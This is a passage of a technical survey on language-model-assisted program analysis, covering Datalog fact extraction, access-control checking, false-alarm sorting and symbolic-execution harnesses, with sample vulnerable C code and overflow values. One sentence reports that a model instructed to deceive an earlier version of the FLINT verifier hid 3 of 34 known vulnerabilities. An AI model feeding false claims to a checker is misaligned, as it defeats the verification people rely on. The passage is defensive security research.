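The form gave the best results with every model, and the agent gave the worst. The agent never solved a task that the form could not, although with the larger Qwen model it used about eight times as much text. The small models gained little from the form because between a third and a half of their entries were invalid. For the larger Qwen model, nearly all of the improvement came from data-flow questions, where correct answers rose from 7 to 15 out of 21. For these questions, the model only has to name a source and a sink in the form, which is close to the model's task in IRIS.

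The experiment favours the form because Narasimhan had already done part of the work by hand, writing the code behind it to cover all 20 tasks. A question that does not fit the form would fail until somebody extended it. The models are also from 2024 and much weaker than current ones, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The ranking may still hold for small models that run on a company's own machines, but it is poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

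Wang, Li and colleagues had a similar experience with a stronger model while developing QLCoder. When they let the agent compile and run CodeQL queries at any time, the results got much worse, because full runs are slow and expensive and the agent used too many of them. They switched to quick syntax checks during each round and one full run at the end. Giving the agent web search or a larger set of tools also made the queries worse.

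Despite these two results, giving a model more to do sometimes helps. QLCoder's chosen tools raised its success rate from 10% to 50%, and MoCQ's generated queries found vulnerabilities that better labels alone did not. In the test where KNighter found none of the 110 bugs, two general coding agents each found about 60% of them. The successful designs all limit what the model can write and use a test to identify specific errors for it to fix. MoCQ's smaller query language and Narasimhan's form are examples of such limits, and ARQ's results without program runs show the effect of leaving out the test.

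Giving the model less to do also makes the result depend more on the analyser, which may not be robust even if it is deterministic. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (November 2026), Cao, Ding and Xu showed that harmless-looking code changes can silence CodeQL alerts without removing the vulnerability. They succeeded for 26% of the 172 vulnerable flows they tried.

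## Language models that turn code into facts for a logic engine

In the designs described so far, the analyser collects facts about a program, such as which function calls which, and the model writes labels or queries. The model can also write the facts. It reads one function at a time and records what the function does in a fixed format. A logic engine then combines the facts from all the functions.

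The main advantage is that the code does not have to compile. Many analysers get their facts from a compiler, which needs every header, library and build setting. *NESA* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 20 build systems and 36 compilers for C and C++ alone. A language model can read a function even when the surrounding code is missing, as in a half-written program or a snippet from a larger project. Some conventional tools, including Joern and one mode of CodeQL, also work without a build, but they may then recover less of the program's structure.

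### How a logic engine combines facts

Datalog is a logic language that researchers have long used for program analysis. A Datalog program consists of facts and of rules that derive new facts from existing ones. Consider three C functions:

```c
void release(struct session *s) {
    free(s);                /* line 2 */
}

void drop(struct session *t) {
    release(t);             /* line 6 */
}

int finish(struct session *c) {
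    drop(c);                /* line 10 */
    return c->id;           /* line 11 */
}
```

`finish` passes `c` to `drop`, which passes it to `release`, which frees the memory. `finish` then reads that memory on line 11. This is a use-after-free, and attackers can exploit such faults if they control what the program stores there next. No single function contains the whole mistake. Six facts describe the code:

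```
frees("free", "ptr").
passes("release", 2, "s", "free", "ptr").
passes("drop", 6, "t", "release", "s").
passes("finish", 10, "c", "drop", "t").
reads("finish", 11, "c").
follows("finish", 10, 11).
```

The first fact comes from a hand-written list of library functions. The second means that on line 2, `release` passes `s` to `free`, which receives it as `ptr`. The last two mean that line 11 reads the memory `c` points to, and that line 11 can run after line 10. Two rules are enough to find the fault:

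```
frees(F, V) :- passes(F, _, V, G, P), frees(G, P).

use_after_free(F, L2, V) :-
    passes(F, L1, V, G, P), frees(G, P),
    follows(F, L1, L2), reads(F, L2, V),
    !reassigned(F, V, L1, L2).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `!` means that no such fact exists. The first rule means that a function frees whatever it passes to another function that frees it. The second rule identifies a use-after-free when a function passes a pointer to a call that frees it and later reads the same memory, without giving the pointer a new value in between.

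The engine applies the rules until they produce no new facts. The first rule yields `frees("release", "s")` and then `frees("drop", "t")`. The second rule then yields `use_after_free("finish", 11, "c")`. The engine can print the chain of facts behind each conclusion, so a person can check that chain against the source code.

But the engine does not compare the facts with the source code. If the model overlooks the call on line 6 and leaves out the third fact, the engine can no longer derive `frees("drop", "t")`. It then reports no fault, and nothing warns the user that a fact is missing. The same happens if the model writes `"d"` instead of `"c"` in the fourth fact, or adds a `reassigned` fact for an assignment that does not exist.

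Errors can also cause false alarms. Suppose a programmer repairs `finish` by assigning a new session to `c` right after the call on line 10. If the model fails to record that assignment, the engine still reports the fault. A missing fact therefore causes a missed fault when a rule needs that fact to be present, and a false alarm when a rule needs it to be absent.

### Small questions and neural relations

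*LLMDFA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind that did not use Datalog, split data-flow analysis into three tasks. First, the model writes a script that uses a parser to find sources and sinks. LLMDFA runs the script on example programs and has the model correct it until the script finds exactly the right sources and sinks. Second, the model determines whether one value can affect another within a single function, and LLMDFA joins these results into paths across functions. Third, a parser collects the branch conditions along each path, and the model writes them as a script for Z3, a widely used SMT solver, which rules out impossible paths.

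For example, one test program divides by `b` only if the absolute value of `b` is greater than 1. A division by zero would need $b = 0$ and $|b| > 1$ at once, and Z3 finds that this is impossible. GPT-3.5 reported a fault here when it judged the code without a solver. However, LLMDFA sends a solver script back for correction only if it crashes. If a script runs but states the wrong condition, Z3 solves that condition instead of the one in the program.

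The table shows the results on Java programs from Juliet, the collection of small test programs, with two models that are now far out of date.

| Fault | GPT-3.5: precision | GPT-3.5: recall | GPT-4: precision | GPT-4: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | 73.8% | 92.2% | 81.4% | 95.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 100% | 92.3% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Command injection | 100% | 78.4% | 100% | 89.2% |

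The scripts found every source and sink, so all the errors came from the other two tasks. For division by zero, only 82% of the paths that LLMDFA with GPT-3.5 accepted as possible were actually possible. The programs for the other two faults had no impossible paths leading to a false report, so they did not test the solver step. On TaintBench, a collection of real Android malware, LLMDFA with GPT-3.5 had a precision of about 75% and a recall of about 60%, compared with 43% and 25% when GPT-3.5 analysed the code directly. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the second task. In one case, the model missed a flow through a function with a loop and exception handling.

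NESA, originally called LLMSA, lets the user define the analysis in a restricted form of Datalog. A parser fills in the symbolic relations, such as which argument matches which parameter. The language model fills in the neural relations from a plain-English definition and a few examples. For instance, to find all the lines that affect a chosen value, the parser works out which conditions control which lines, and the model works out which values depend on which. On average, an analysis needs 11 rules and about three neural relations, and the user does not have to know how a compiler works.

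NESA evaluates the symbolic relations first so that it can send the model narrower queries. For example, a query can request only the values that affect `c` on line 11, rather than every pair of dependent values in the program. NESA also stores each answer to avoid repeating a query.

NESA had a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 84.6% in finding the lines that affect a value. On TaintBench, it found 55 of 70 flows (78.6%) with a precision of 66.3%. LLMDFA's test used a different selection of flows, so the two results are not directly comparable. NESA also found 13 memory leaks in real programs, and developers fixed all of them. Wrong answers from the model lead to wrong facts, but NESA can make mistakes even when every fact is right. Its rules do not distinguish between calls to the same function from different places, so a value that enters through one call can appear to come out of another.

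### NeuroLog: from source code to a confirmed fault

*NeuroLog* (Rawat, 2026) applies the approach to C libraries. It first uses Tree-sitter, a parser that tolerates incomplete code, to record parameters, calls and the order of statements. It then works backwards from dangerous operations, such as allocating or copying memory, and keeps the functions that can lead to one.

Next, the model reads each of these functions and fills in facts of about a dozen fixed types, including assignments, arithmetic, type conversions and checks on variables. The format prevents the model from inventing new types of fact, but the model can still fill in a fact incorrectly. About 30 Datalog rules then combine the facts across functions.

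One test case was a known fault in stb_vorbis, an audio decoder. The program reads a 32-bit length from a file, allocates one byte more than that length, then writes that many bytes. The model records the read, the addition and the allocation as separate facts. The rules mark the length as tainted because the function that reads it is on a list of sources. They carry the taint through the addition and report that an attacker controls the size of the allocation.

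The Datalog rules do not determine whether a path can actually occur, so NeuroLog gives Z3 the arithmetic and the checks along the path. For stb_vorbis, the solver looks for a 32-bit length $\ell$ with

$$(\ell + 1) \bmod 2^{32} < \ell.$$

It returns $\ell = 2^{32} - 1$, for which the sum wraps round to zero and the program allocates no space for the data. If the formula has no solution, NeuroLog moves the report to a lower tier but does not delete it. Keeping the report matters because a wrong fact can make a real fault look impossible.

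The last stage, which is optional, tries to confirm a finding. A model uses the solver's values to write a program that generates an input file, and NeuroLog runs the target on that file. This stage does need a working build, because the target must be compiled with AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. For stb_vorbis, it produced a 102-byte file that stopped the decoder with an oversized allocation. This confirms that the file controls the allocation size but does not demonstrate the out-of-bounds write.

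Rawat used DeepSeek V4-Flash, a small 2026 model, to extract the facts. Processing 128 functions took 37 seconds and cost half a cent. NeuroLog rediscovered faults in stb, cJSON, FFmpeg and curl. Rawat lists 11 rediscoveries: five are supported by crashes or sanitizer reports, five by a match with the published description, and one by only a partial match. The list includes a critical overflow in curl, CVE-2023-38545, but NeuroLog found it with a rule that Rawat wrote during the curl audit. NeuroLog also found five memory faults in the current version of libarchive, a library for compressed files. Nobody had reported four of them before.

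The evaluation does not include precision, recall, or a comparison with CodeQL or Joern on the same code. After filtering, 295 findings in FFmpeg still remained to be reviewed. NeuroLog can clearly find serious faults, but it is unknown how many false alarms a user must read to find one.

When extracting facts from libxml2, an XML library, the model made an error that had the same effect as deleting a fact from the `finish` example. The code allocates `lenn + lenp + 2` bytes. The model recorded the result of the addition as `tmp` but the size of the allocation as the text `lenn + lenp + 2`. The rules could not connect the two, so NeuroLog missed an overflow in six places. Rawat added a rule that links an addition to any allocation within the next two lines. The new rule produced 181 candidates, including all six overflows.

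Other errors come from the logic. For example, the rules do not cover memory that a function frees only under certain conditions. In FFmpeg, NeuroLog also reported a negative length that could never occur, because the solver's formula did not capture how two pointers were related. Five rounds of trying to produce a crash failed.

Rawat expects the model's mistakes to cause missed faults, not false alarms. This is true for rules that need a fact to be present, but some of NeuroLog's rules look for missing checks, such as an upper limit on a loop counter. If the model overlooks a check, these rules raise a false alarm.

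### Fragments that do not compile

*SYMLIFT* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on functions taken out of their projects. Clang could compile all 600 of the paper's complete Juliet programs, but only 12% of the functions cut out of them. SymLift completed its analysis for 91% of the programs and 90% of the functions.

SymLift's model translates the function into a simplified form of LLVM IR, the low-level language that Clang uses internally, instead of writing facts directly. A parser checks the structure of the translation, for instance that every jump has a destination, and extracts the facts. Datalog rules then look for six types of fault. The parser can catch a malformed translation but not a well-formed one that misrepresents the code.

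The extra step improved the results. On the small programs in FormAI, SymLift had an F1 score of 94.4%, compared with 65.7% when Chen and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to write facts directly. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

They also tested SymLift on 1,371 functions from real projects, 1,171 of them with a known vulnerability. With the specially trained model, precision was 98.2% and recall 85.9%. They then replaced this model with four general-purpose ones in turn, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Opus 5, keeping the rules the same. Precision was still 89–90%, but recall fell to 14–18%. For this task, training on a compiler's output evidently mattered far more than general ability.

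The precision figure is weak evidence of how rarely SymLift would flag correct code. SymLift completed its analysis for 76% of the functions, or about 1,047, and 1,006 of these were correct detections. If both figures come from the same run, SymLift analysed at most 41 of the 200 functions without a known vulnerability, and raised no alarm on the others because the analysis had failed. The test does show that SymLift can tell one type of fault from another.

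Chen and colleagues traced several missed faults to the translation. In one case, the model hit its output limit before translating the division that caused the fault. In another, it merged two assignments to a pointer, so a check on the old value seemed to protect the new one. A third miss came from the rules, which didn't describe what an external function did with a resource. The rules matter most for precision. Removing those that recognise safety checks and settle overlapping reports raised false alarms from 18 to 313, with the translations unchanged.

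### A model that edits the facts

The model has a smaller role in LeanGuard, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*. A parser lists the dangerous operations in a C or C++ function and everything that might protect them, such as a check for a null pointer. The model can then remove entries or add missing ones. LeanGuard accepts an addition only if it quotes a real line of the function, and blocks the removal of entries that match a hand-written list of high-risk operations. Ordinary code then pairs each operation with the protections that cover it, and the proof assistant Lean checks that every operation has at least one.

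Lean's proof applies only to the list of facts it receives, not to the C code, because the pairing is complete before Lean runs. For buffer overflows, the pairing can fall back on matching names alone, so a check that mentions the right buffer but tests the wrong limit may count as protection. An operation may also appear unprotected because of a parsing error. A final set of hand-written rules therefore weighs Lean's result against the model's own assessment, which sometimes prevails.

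Zhao and colleagues tested LeanGuard with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 801 functions, about half of them vulnerable. For use-after-free faults, it raised average recall over three runs from 22% to 39% and precision from 61% to 67%, compared with the model alone. For null pointers, recall rose from 68% to 86%, but precision stayed at 56%, hardly better than flagging every function. The parser's list still helped, since the model flagged nearly every function in the null-pointer test when it had to find the operations and checks itself. But if the parser misses an operation and the model does not add it, the later stages cannot recover it.

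### Faults that depend on intent

Broken access control, where one user can read or change another user's data, varies between programs more than memory faults do, which look much the same everywhere. Whether an access is a fault depends on whom the developers meant to allow, and the permission check may be a comparison, a database query or a setting in another file. Conventional rules usually cover only one programming framework.

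*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents FLINT, a system for finding these faults in web applications. For each function that answers outside requests, the language model lists the stored objects a request can select, the operations on them and the checks that restrict the user. FLINT accepts the listed operations without verifying them, but it verifies the checks with its own data-flow analysis instead of Datalog. An operation the model invents can therefore cause a false alarm, but an invented check should not hide a fault.

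In one application, a function deletes access tokens, which other programs use to log in. Before deleting a token, it calls a permission library to check whether the user may delete a token with a given owner. But it supplies the current user as the owner instead of looking up who owns the token, so the check always passes. Any user who knows a token's identifier can delete that token. The model cited this check as a valid defence. FLINT traced the origin of each value in the check, found that none came from the stored token, and rejected the defence.

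A check must also apply on every path to the operation. FLINT tracks the user's authority over each object as a level: 0 for none, 1 for reading, 2 for writing and 3 for full control. A verified check raises the level. Where two branches with levels $a_1$ and $a_2$ meet, FLINT keeps the lower one, $\min(a_1, a_2)$. Reading an object requires at least level 1, and changing or deleting it requires at least level 2.

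Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of 57 open-source applications, and Yang and colleagues confirmed each with a working exploit. They also compared FLINT with asking the same model directly and with two coding agents running on that model, using 69 known vulnerabilities before and after the developers' fix. The percentages are averages over 35 projects.

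| Method | Vulnerable versions reported | Fixed versions reported | Only the vulnerable version reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Direct question about the same code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |

FLINT did much better than asking the model directly, but both agents, which could read the whole project, did better still. Claude Code cost four to five times as much as FLINT. FLINT's main weakness was that it often could not verify the new check in the fixed versions. The error is in the logic, since the model may have described the check correctly.

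Extraction errors are harder to notice because FLINT never checks an operation that the model leaves out. When Yang and colleagues switched to the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it listed no operations in 22 of 141 cases, compared with 6 for the original, smaller model. The share of pairs that FLINT told apart fell to 29.6%, perhaps partly because they had written the prompts for the smaller model.

FLINT verified checks more reliably. Yang and colleagues gave it 2,926 false claims about checks, and none led it to clear an operation that they knew to be unprotected. A model instructed to deceive an earlier version had hidden 3 of 34 known vulnerabilities, so they added rules to close the gaps.

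FLINT still treats each permission as covering what its name suggests, because the code does not contain the developers' policy. In five complete applications, it reported definite faults in 49% of the 786 functions that handle requests, so users depend on its ranking. Yang and colleagues read all 24 reports in the category where the model had also described an attack. Eight were real or plausible faults, seven had little impact, and nine were not faults, including five where the developers had allowed the access on purpose.

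## Sorting true alarms from false ones

Most of the systems described so far produce a list of alarms that someone has to read. For a large codebase, the list can contain thousands of alarms, most of them false. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) identifies false alarms as a main reason developers ignore or abandon static analysers. A language model can dismiss the alarms it judges false before anyone reads the list, as in the last step of IRIS, but it may also dismiss real faults.

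### Base rates and the cost of a wrong dismissal

How much a sorter helps depends on the base rate, the share of alarms that are real. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $r$ the share of real alarms that the sorter keeps and $s$ the share of false alarms that it dismisses. The precision of what remains is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-s)}.$$

Suppose an analyser raises 1,000 alarms and 20 of them are real, so $\pi = 0.02$. The table shows what four sorters would leave.

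| Real alarms kept | False alarms dismissed | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 18 | 10 | 64% | 99% |
| 100% | 60% | 20 | 392 | 5% | 61% |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | none | 98% |

When only 2% of alarms are real, a sorter that is right about 90% of real alarms and 90% of false ones still leaves more than five false alarms for each real one. Accuracy, the share of all alarms sorted correctly, is a poor measure when real alarms are this rare, because a sorter that dismissed every alarm would be 98% accurate without finding any real ones.

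The two kinds of error also have different consequences, since keeping a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while dismissing a real one leaves a bug in the program. The sorter in the top row dismisses 884 alarms, including two that point to real bugs. If reading an alarm takes 15 minutes, this saves 221 hours, which is worthwhile only if each missed bug causes less than about 110 hours of work. A security hole in a widely used product can cause far more. Spot checks would probably miss the two bugs as well, since a reviewer who rereads 50 of the dismissed alarms has only an 11% chance of coming across one.

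This calculation assumes that somebody would otherwise have read all 1,000 alarms. If the team would have ignored the list, finding 18 bugs is a clear gain.

### Alarm sorting at Tencent

The Chinese technology company Tencent runs its own static analyser, BkCheck, on every code change, and its staff review the alarms by hand. When a developer judges an alarm false, a second person checks that decision. Each round of review takes about 10 minutes per alarm, according to the five employees whom Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*.

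Du and colleagues collected 433 alarms about null pointers, array bounds and division by zero from Tencent's advertising software. Reviewers had judged 105 real and 328 false, a false alarm rate of 76%. The rate was above 90% before the researchers removed duplicates, outdated code, and alarms with missing context or no clear verdict.

They then tested several ways of sorting these alarms with a model. The simplest was to ask the model whether the alarm was real. LLM4PFA performed best. It uses static analysis to collect the conditions along the path to the suspected fault, then a model working as an agent uses these conditions and the surrounding code to judge whether the program can take that path.

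| Method and model | Real bugs kept | False alarms dismissed | Cost per alarm | Time per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 26% | $0.065 | 13 s |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 88% | 94% | $0.12 | 17 s |
| LLM4PFA, DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 95% | $0.0025 | 58 s |
| LLM4PFA, Qwen 3 Coder | 79% | 98% | $0.0056 | 16 s |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 75% | 98% | $0.02 | 13 s |

The most expensive option costs 12 cents per alarm, while a human reviewer spends 10 to 20 minutes on each one. But LLM4PFA wrongly dismisses between an eighth and a quarter of the real bugs. According to Du and colleagues, companies expect a sorter to keep at least 90% of them, so they recommend using LLM4PFA to replace only one of the two rounds of human review. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones might miss fewer bugs. The alarms that every method got wrong tended to be in long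 functions with many nested conditions.

LineVul, an older classifier without a large language model, reached a misleading 76% accuracy in the study by dismissing every alarm.

With Claude Opus 4, 83% of the alarms that LLM4PFA kept were real. This precision is high partly because about a quarter of all the alarms in the test were real. At the same error rates, precision would be 23% if only 20 of 1,000 alarms were real.

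Error rates may also change from one codebase to another. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four sets of hand-labelled warnings that the models had not seen. The best model's F1 score for recognising false alarms ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the sets. Having models debate each other, or taking the most consistent answer from several runs, mostly did not help. General coding agents can also sort warnings effectively. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that such agents recognised up to 93.3% of false CodeQL alerts in real projects, although aggressive filtering could also suppress alerts about true vulnerabilities.

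### BugLens: the model reasons in fixed steps

A model asked to judge an alarm directly often classifies the code as safe because there is a check near the suspicious line, without analysing whether that check prevents the bug. *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces BugLens, which is designed to prevent this mistake by making the model follow the steps of a conventional program analysis.

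BugLens first assumes that an attacker can set the tainted value to anything and that no check prevents it, then works out what would happen. In the `store` function from earlier, the program would overwrite memory, so the alarm stays. But kernel code sometimes lets a number overflow on purpose, for instance when it compares times, and BugLens can dismiss such an alarm at once. Li and colleagues tested this stage with OpenAI's o3-mini on 120 alarms, 22 of them real. It dismissed 60 of the 98 false alarms and none of the real ones. Without the instruction to ignore checks, it dismissed five real ones.

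For the remaining alarms, the model has to:

1. work out the conditions under which the program reaches the dangerous operation;
2. trace the value back towards its source and collect the checks along the way;
3. list the paths through each check, with the condition for each path and the range of values it allows;
4. combine the results and decide whether a harmful value can still get through.

Suppose the program passes `n` through this function before it calls `store`:

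```c
int limit(int strict, int n) {
    if (strict && n > 16)
        n = 16;
    return n;
}
```

In step 3, the model has two cases to list. The result is at most 16 if `strict` is on, and is `n` unchanged if it is off. The model should therefore keep the alarm unless it can establish that `strict` is always on. To check this, it can request the definitions of other functions and variables.

The prompts also contain worked examples of distinctions that models often miss. For example, if a program sets `u = v + 1` and stops when `u` is negative, then `v` must be at least −1 whenever the program continues. If the program instead resets a negative `u` to 0 and continues, `v` may still be less than −1.

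Li and colleagues tested BugLens on alarms that Suture, a taint analyser built for kernel code, had raised about Android's Linux kernel drivers. Suture's developers had already sorted these alarms in a partly automated review.

| Method | Real bugs kept | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suture alone | 24 | 227 | 10% |
| Suture with its developers' review | 20 | 25 | 44% |
| Suture with BugLens | 24 | 9 | 72% |

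BugLens kept alarms for four real bugs that the human reviewers had dismissed. One involved a check that looked effective but that a program could bypass. On a smaller set of 24 CodeQL alarms, BugLens kept the only real bug and raised precision from 4% to 33%. Analysing each alarm cost 7 to 10 cents and took about two minutes.

These results come from o3-mini, which Li and colleagues chose as their main model because it did best on this task. On the 120 alarms, it lost none of the 22 real bugs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 13 with the same prompts. o3-mini did lose some bugs in individual runs, but BugLens avoided those losses by taking a majority vote. The fixed steps clearly helped, since o3-mini lost 18 of the 22 bugs when it had to answer a direct question instead.

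No tool checks this reasoning. The count of lost bugs also includes only bugs that somebody had recognised. If BugLens and the human reviewers had both dismissed a real bug, the evaluation would have recorded a correct dismissal, and a later system found such a case.

### Evident: the model builds a harness and an analyser decides

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that one run of the program that triggers a bug is enough to confirm it, but dismissing an alarm requires ruling out every such run, which a plausible explanation does not do. The paper's system, Evident, shares some of its developers with BugLens, but it does not let the model decide whether an alarm is real.

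Eva, part of the Frama-C toolkit for analysing C programs, makes the decision. It calculates the values that each variable may hold, and when it cannot be exact, it includes extra values rather than omitting possible ones. Eva cannot analyse a whole kernel, so the model writes a harness that sets up the necessary objects and calls the relevant driver code. The model can look up definitions and callers while writing the harness.

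The bug that BugLens and the human reviewers had both missed was in an Android audio driver. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```c
int items[16];

int put(struct control *c) {
    if (c->value > 16)           /* value is a 64-bit number */
        return -1;
    int n = c->value;            /* n has only 32 bits */
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        items[i] = 0;
    return 0;
}
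```

An attacker can make the loop write past the end of `items` by setting `value` to $-(2^{32} - 17)$. This number is negative, so it passes the check, which seems to limit `n` to a safe maximum of 16. Copying `value` into `n` keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so `n` becomes 17.

Moving the decision to Eva would not help if the harness contained the same mistake. A model that believes the check might write:

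```c
int main(void) {
    struct control c;
    c.value = Frama_C_interval(0, 16);   /* too strict */
    put(&c);
}
```

Eva would examine every value from 0 to 16 and correctly conclude that none causes an overflow. But the harness leaves out the attacker's value, so the proof would hide a real bug. Evident requires the model to write `c.value = abstract_value(c.value)` instead. This lets `value` be any number its type allows, and Eva then finds the overflow.

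Before accepting a harness, Evident checks that the model has not narrowed any input connected to the alarm, for example by setting a whole structure to zero. A quick run of Eva shows whether the harness reaches the reported line and the points on the way to it. Evident also looks for other variables that could affect the result, such as a global flag that switches a safety check on. The harness must allow all values of such a variable unless trusted setup code fixes it. If a harness fails, the model gets the errors and tries again. If no attempt passes, the alarm remains unresolved.

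A dismissal by Evident means that the reported error is unreachable under the harness and its assumptions. Let $P$ be the original program, $H$ the harness and $e$ the error. The dismissal carries over to the original program if

$$e \text{ reachable in } P \;\Rightarrow\; e \text{ reachable in } H.$$

Evident does not prove this implication. Its checks catch common violations, but a harness could pass them all and still omit a run that triggers the fault. The result also depends on hand-written models of kernel functions, such as memory allocation, and does not cover faults caused by interactions between threads. The harness therefore remains partly unchecked, though anyone can read it and test it further.

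Li and colleagues evaluated Evident with GPT-5.5 on 200 alarms about Android kernel drivers, 126 from Suture and 74 from a CodeQL-based detector. Forty of the 200 alarms were real bugs.

| Evident's result | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 0 | 111 |
| Kept as a possible bug | 40 | 28 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 21 |

It classified 151 of the 200 alarms correctly and dismissed none of the confirmed bugs. Most of the 28 false alarms that it kept depended on facts unavailable to Eva, such as the relation between a pointer and a field that records its length. A person would still have to read 89 of the alarms. In an October 2026 revision of the evaluation, it dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and again none of the bugs.

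Forty bugs is a small sample, and 39 of them came from two driver modules. Even if the bugs were independent, a sorter that misses 7% of real bugs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing none of the 40. The labels are also imperfect, because they come from earlier studies and manual review.

### The two designs on the same alarms

Li and colleagues also ran BugLens and OpenAI's coding agent Codex on the 126 Suture alarms, of which 39 were real and 87 false. Codex could search the entire kernel source.

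| Method | Real bugs dismissed, of 39 | False alarms dismissed, of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| BugLens, o3-mini | 17 | 64 |
| BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 14 | 58 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 18 | 55 |
| Evident, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 55 |

The two evaluations define a bug differently, so this result does not directly contradict the earlier finding that BugLens lost no bugs. The BugLens study counted only faults with a security impact. The Evident study counted any reachable error, so Li and colleagues removed the stage of BugLens that judges impact. The comparison still shows that the model's reasoning about whether an error can occur is much less reliable than the BugLens results suggest.

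If the rates with GPT-5.5 held for 1,000 alarms with 20 real ones, BugLens would leave about 340 alarms to read, 13 of them real. Evident would leave about 380, including all 20 real ones. A reviewer using Evident would spend about ten more hours reading alarms and find seven more bugs.

Many of the lost bugs involved a check that the model relied on too readily. Some models assumed that the driver's framework already validated the input, which is true of later Linux versions but not of the one under analysis. In Evident, a harness cannot rely on a check that is absent from the source code.

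The harness checks are essential to this result. Without them, Evident's accuracy on the 126 alarms rose from 75% to 77%, but it dismissed six real bugs, or seven when the model could also choose the input ranges. A design in which fixed rules determined most of the harness dismissed no real bugs but left 80 alarms unresolved. The model therefore helps by making many more alarms analysable.

With a weaker model, Evident mainly resolves fewer alarms. GPT-5.4 mini left 41 of the 126 alarms unresolved, including 12 real bugs, but Evident still dismissed no real bugs. Each alarm costs about 50 cents and takes about ten minutes of computing. That is several times the cost of BugLens with o3-mini, but less than half the cost of Codex. A team could save money by starting with a cheap model and passing only the unresolved alarms to a stronger one.

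In the October version, Li and colleagues also gave the model Eva's results and let it make the final decision. Its decisions mostly matched Eva's. Where they differed, the model dismissed some confirmed bugs, and overall it did not filter out more false alarms.

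## Writing the harness for symbolic execution and model checking

Evident has a model write harnesses so that an analyser can check existing alarms. Harnesses also let symbolic execution and bounded model checking search for new faults in programs too large to analyse whole.

### Why symbolic execution rarely ran on large programs

One obstacle is the number of paths, which can double at every branch that depends on an unknown input. Loops make this worse because each extra pass counts as a new path. A loop with one two-way choice per pass can produce $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) paths in 100 passes.

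*Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution engine for C and C++, can spend its whole time budget in a loop and never reach the faulty code after the loop. The paper's system, KLEECopilot, uses a language model to mark suspicious lines. KLEE then prioritises paths that lead to these lines and paths that leave loops containing none. KLEECopilot found 87 distinct violations, 24% more than EMPC, an earlier method of choosing paths. A wrong mark wastes time but cannot make KLEE report a nonexistent fault.

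Better path selection does not remove the need for a harness. Consider `deliver`, a function deep inside a large program:

```c
struct msg {
    char  *out;       /* where the copy goes */
    char  *in;        /* where it comes from */
    size_t size;      /* how many bytes to copy */
    /* ... many more fields ... */
};

int deliver(struct msg *m) {
    if (m->out == NULL)
        return -1;
    if (!permitted(m))              /* defined in another file */
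        return -1;
    memcpy(m->out, m->in, m->size);
    return 0;
}
```

`memcpy` copies `size` bytes without checking whether they fit. To analyse `deliver` on its own, somebody has to create a message for it and replace `permitted`, which may depend on files, the operating system or thousands of lines of other code. A harness for KLEE might look like this:

```c
int permitted(struct msg *m) {      /* stub */
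    int r;
    klee_make_symbolic(&r, sizeof r, "r");
    return r;
}

int main(void) {                    /* driver */
    struct msg *m = calloc(1, sizeof *m);
    m->out = malloc(16);
    m->in  = malloc(512);
    size_t size;
    klee_make_symbolic(&size, sizeof size, "size");
    klee_assume(size > 16 && size <= 512);
    m->size = size;
    deliver(m);
}
```

The driver creates a message with a 16-byte destination and an unknown size between 17 and 512. The stub lets `permitted` return any value. KLEE quickly finds a write past the end of `out` when the size is 17.

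Real harnesses are much harder to write. *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GNU Binutils, a 1.84-million-line set of tools for working with compiled programs. One function needs a structure with over 40 fields, including function pointers and other structures. Whoever writes the harness has to know which fields matter, which can be zero and which should be unknown.

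### How SAILOR builds a harness

SAILOR, a system by Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, automates this work. It starts by running 34 CodeQL queries, 21 of them custom-written, to find places that might contain a memory fault. One custom query flags calls such as the `memcpy` in `deliver`, where nothing nearby limits the length. SAILOR then discards locations in tests, examples and generated files. In Binutils, this reduced 19,140 locations to 1,260.

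For each remaining location, a language model receives the suspicious line, a description of the possible fault, the names of nearby calls and a template for the safety condition. For `deliver`, the template would require `size` to be no larger than either buffer. The model has up to 60 turns. It first reads type definitions and callers, then writes the driver, the stubs and a cut-down copy of the code that leads to the suspicious line.

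The model keeps the number of paths manageable by switching off branches that lead away from the suspicious line, reducing loops around it to a single pass and removing unused fields from structures. It also places an always-failing assertion just after the suspicious line. If KLEE reports that this assertion failed, the harness reached the line without causing a memory error.

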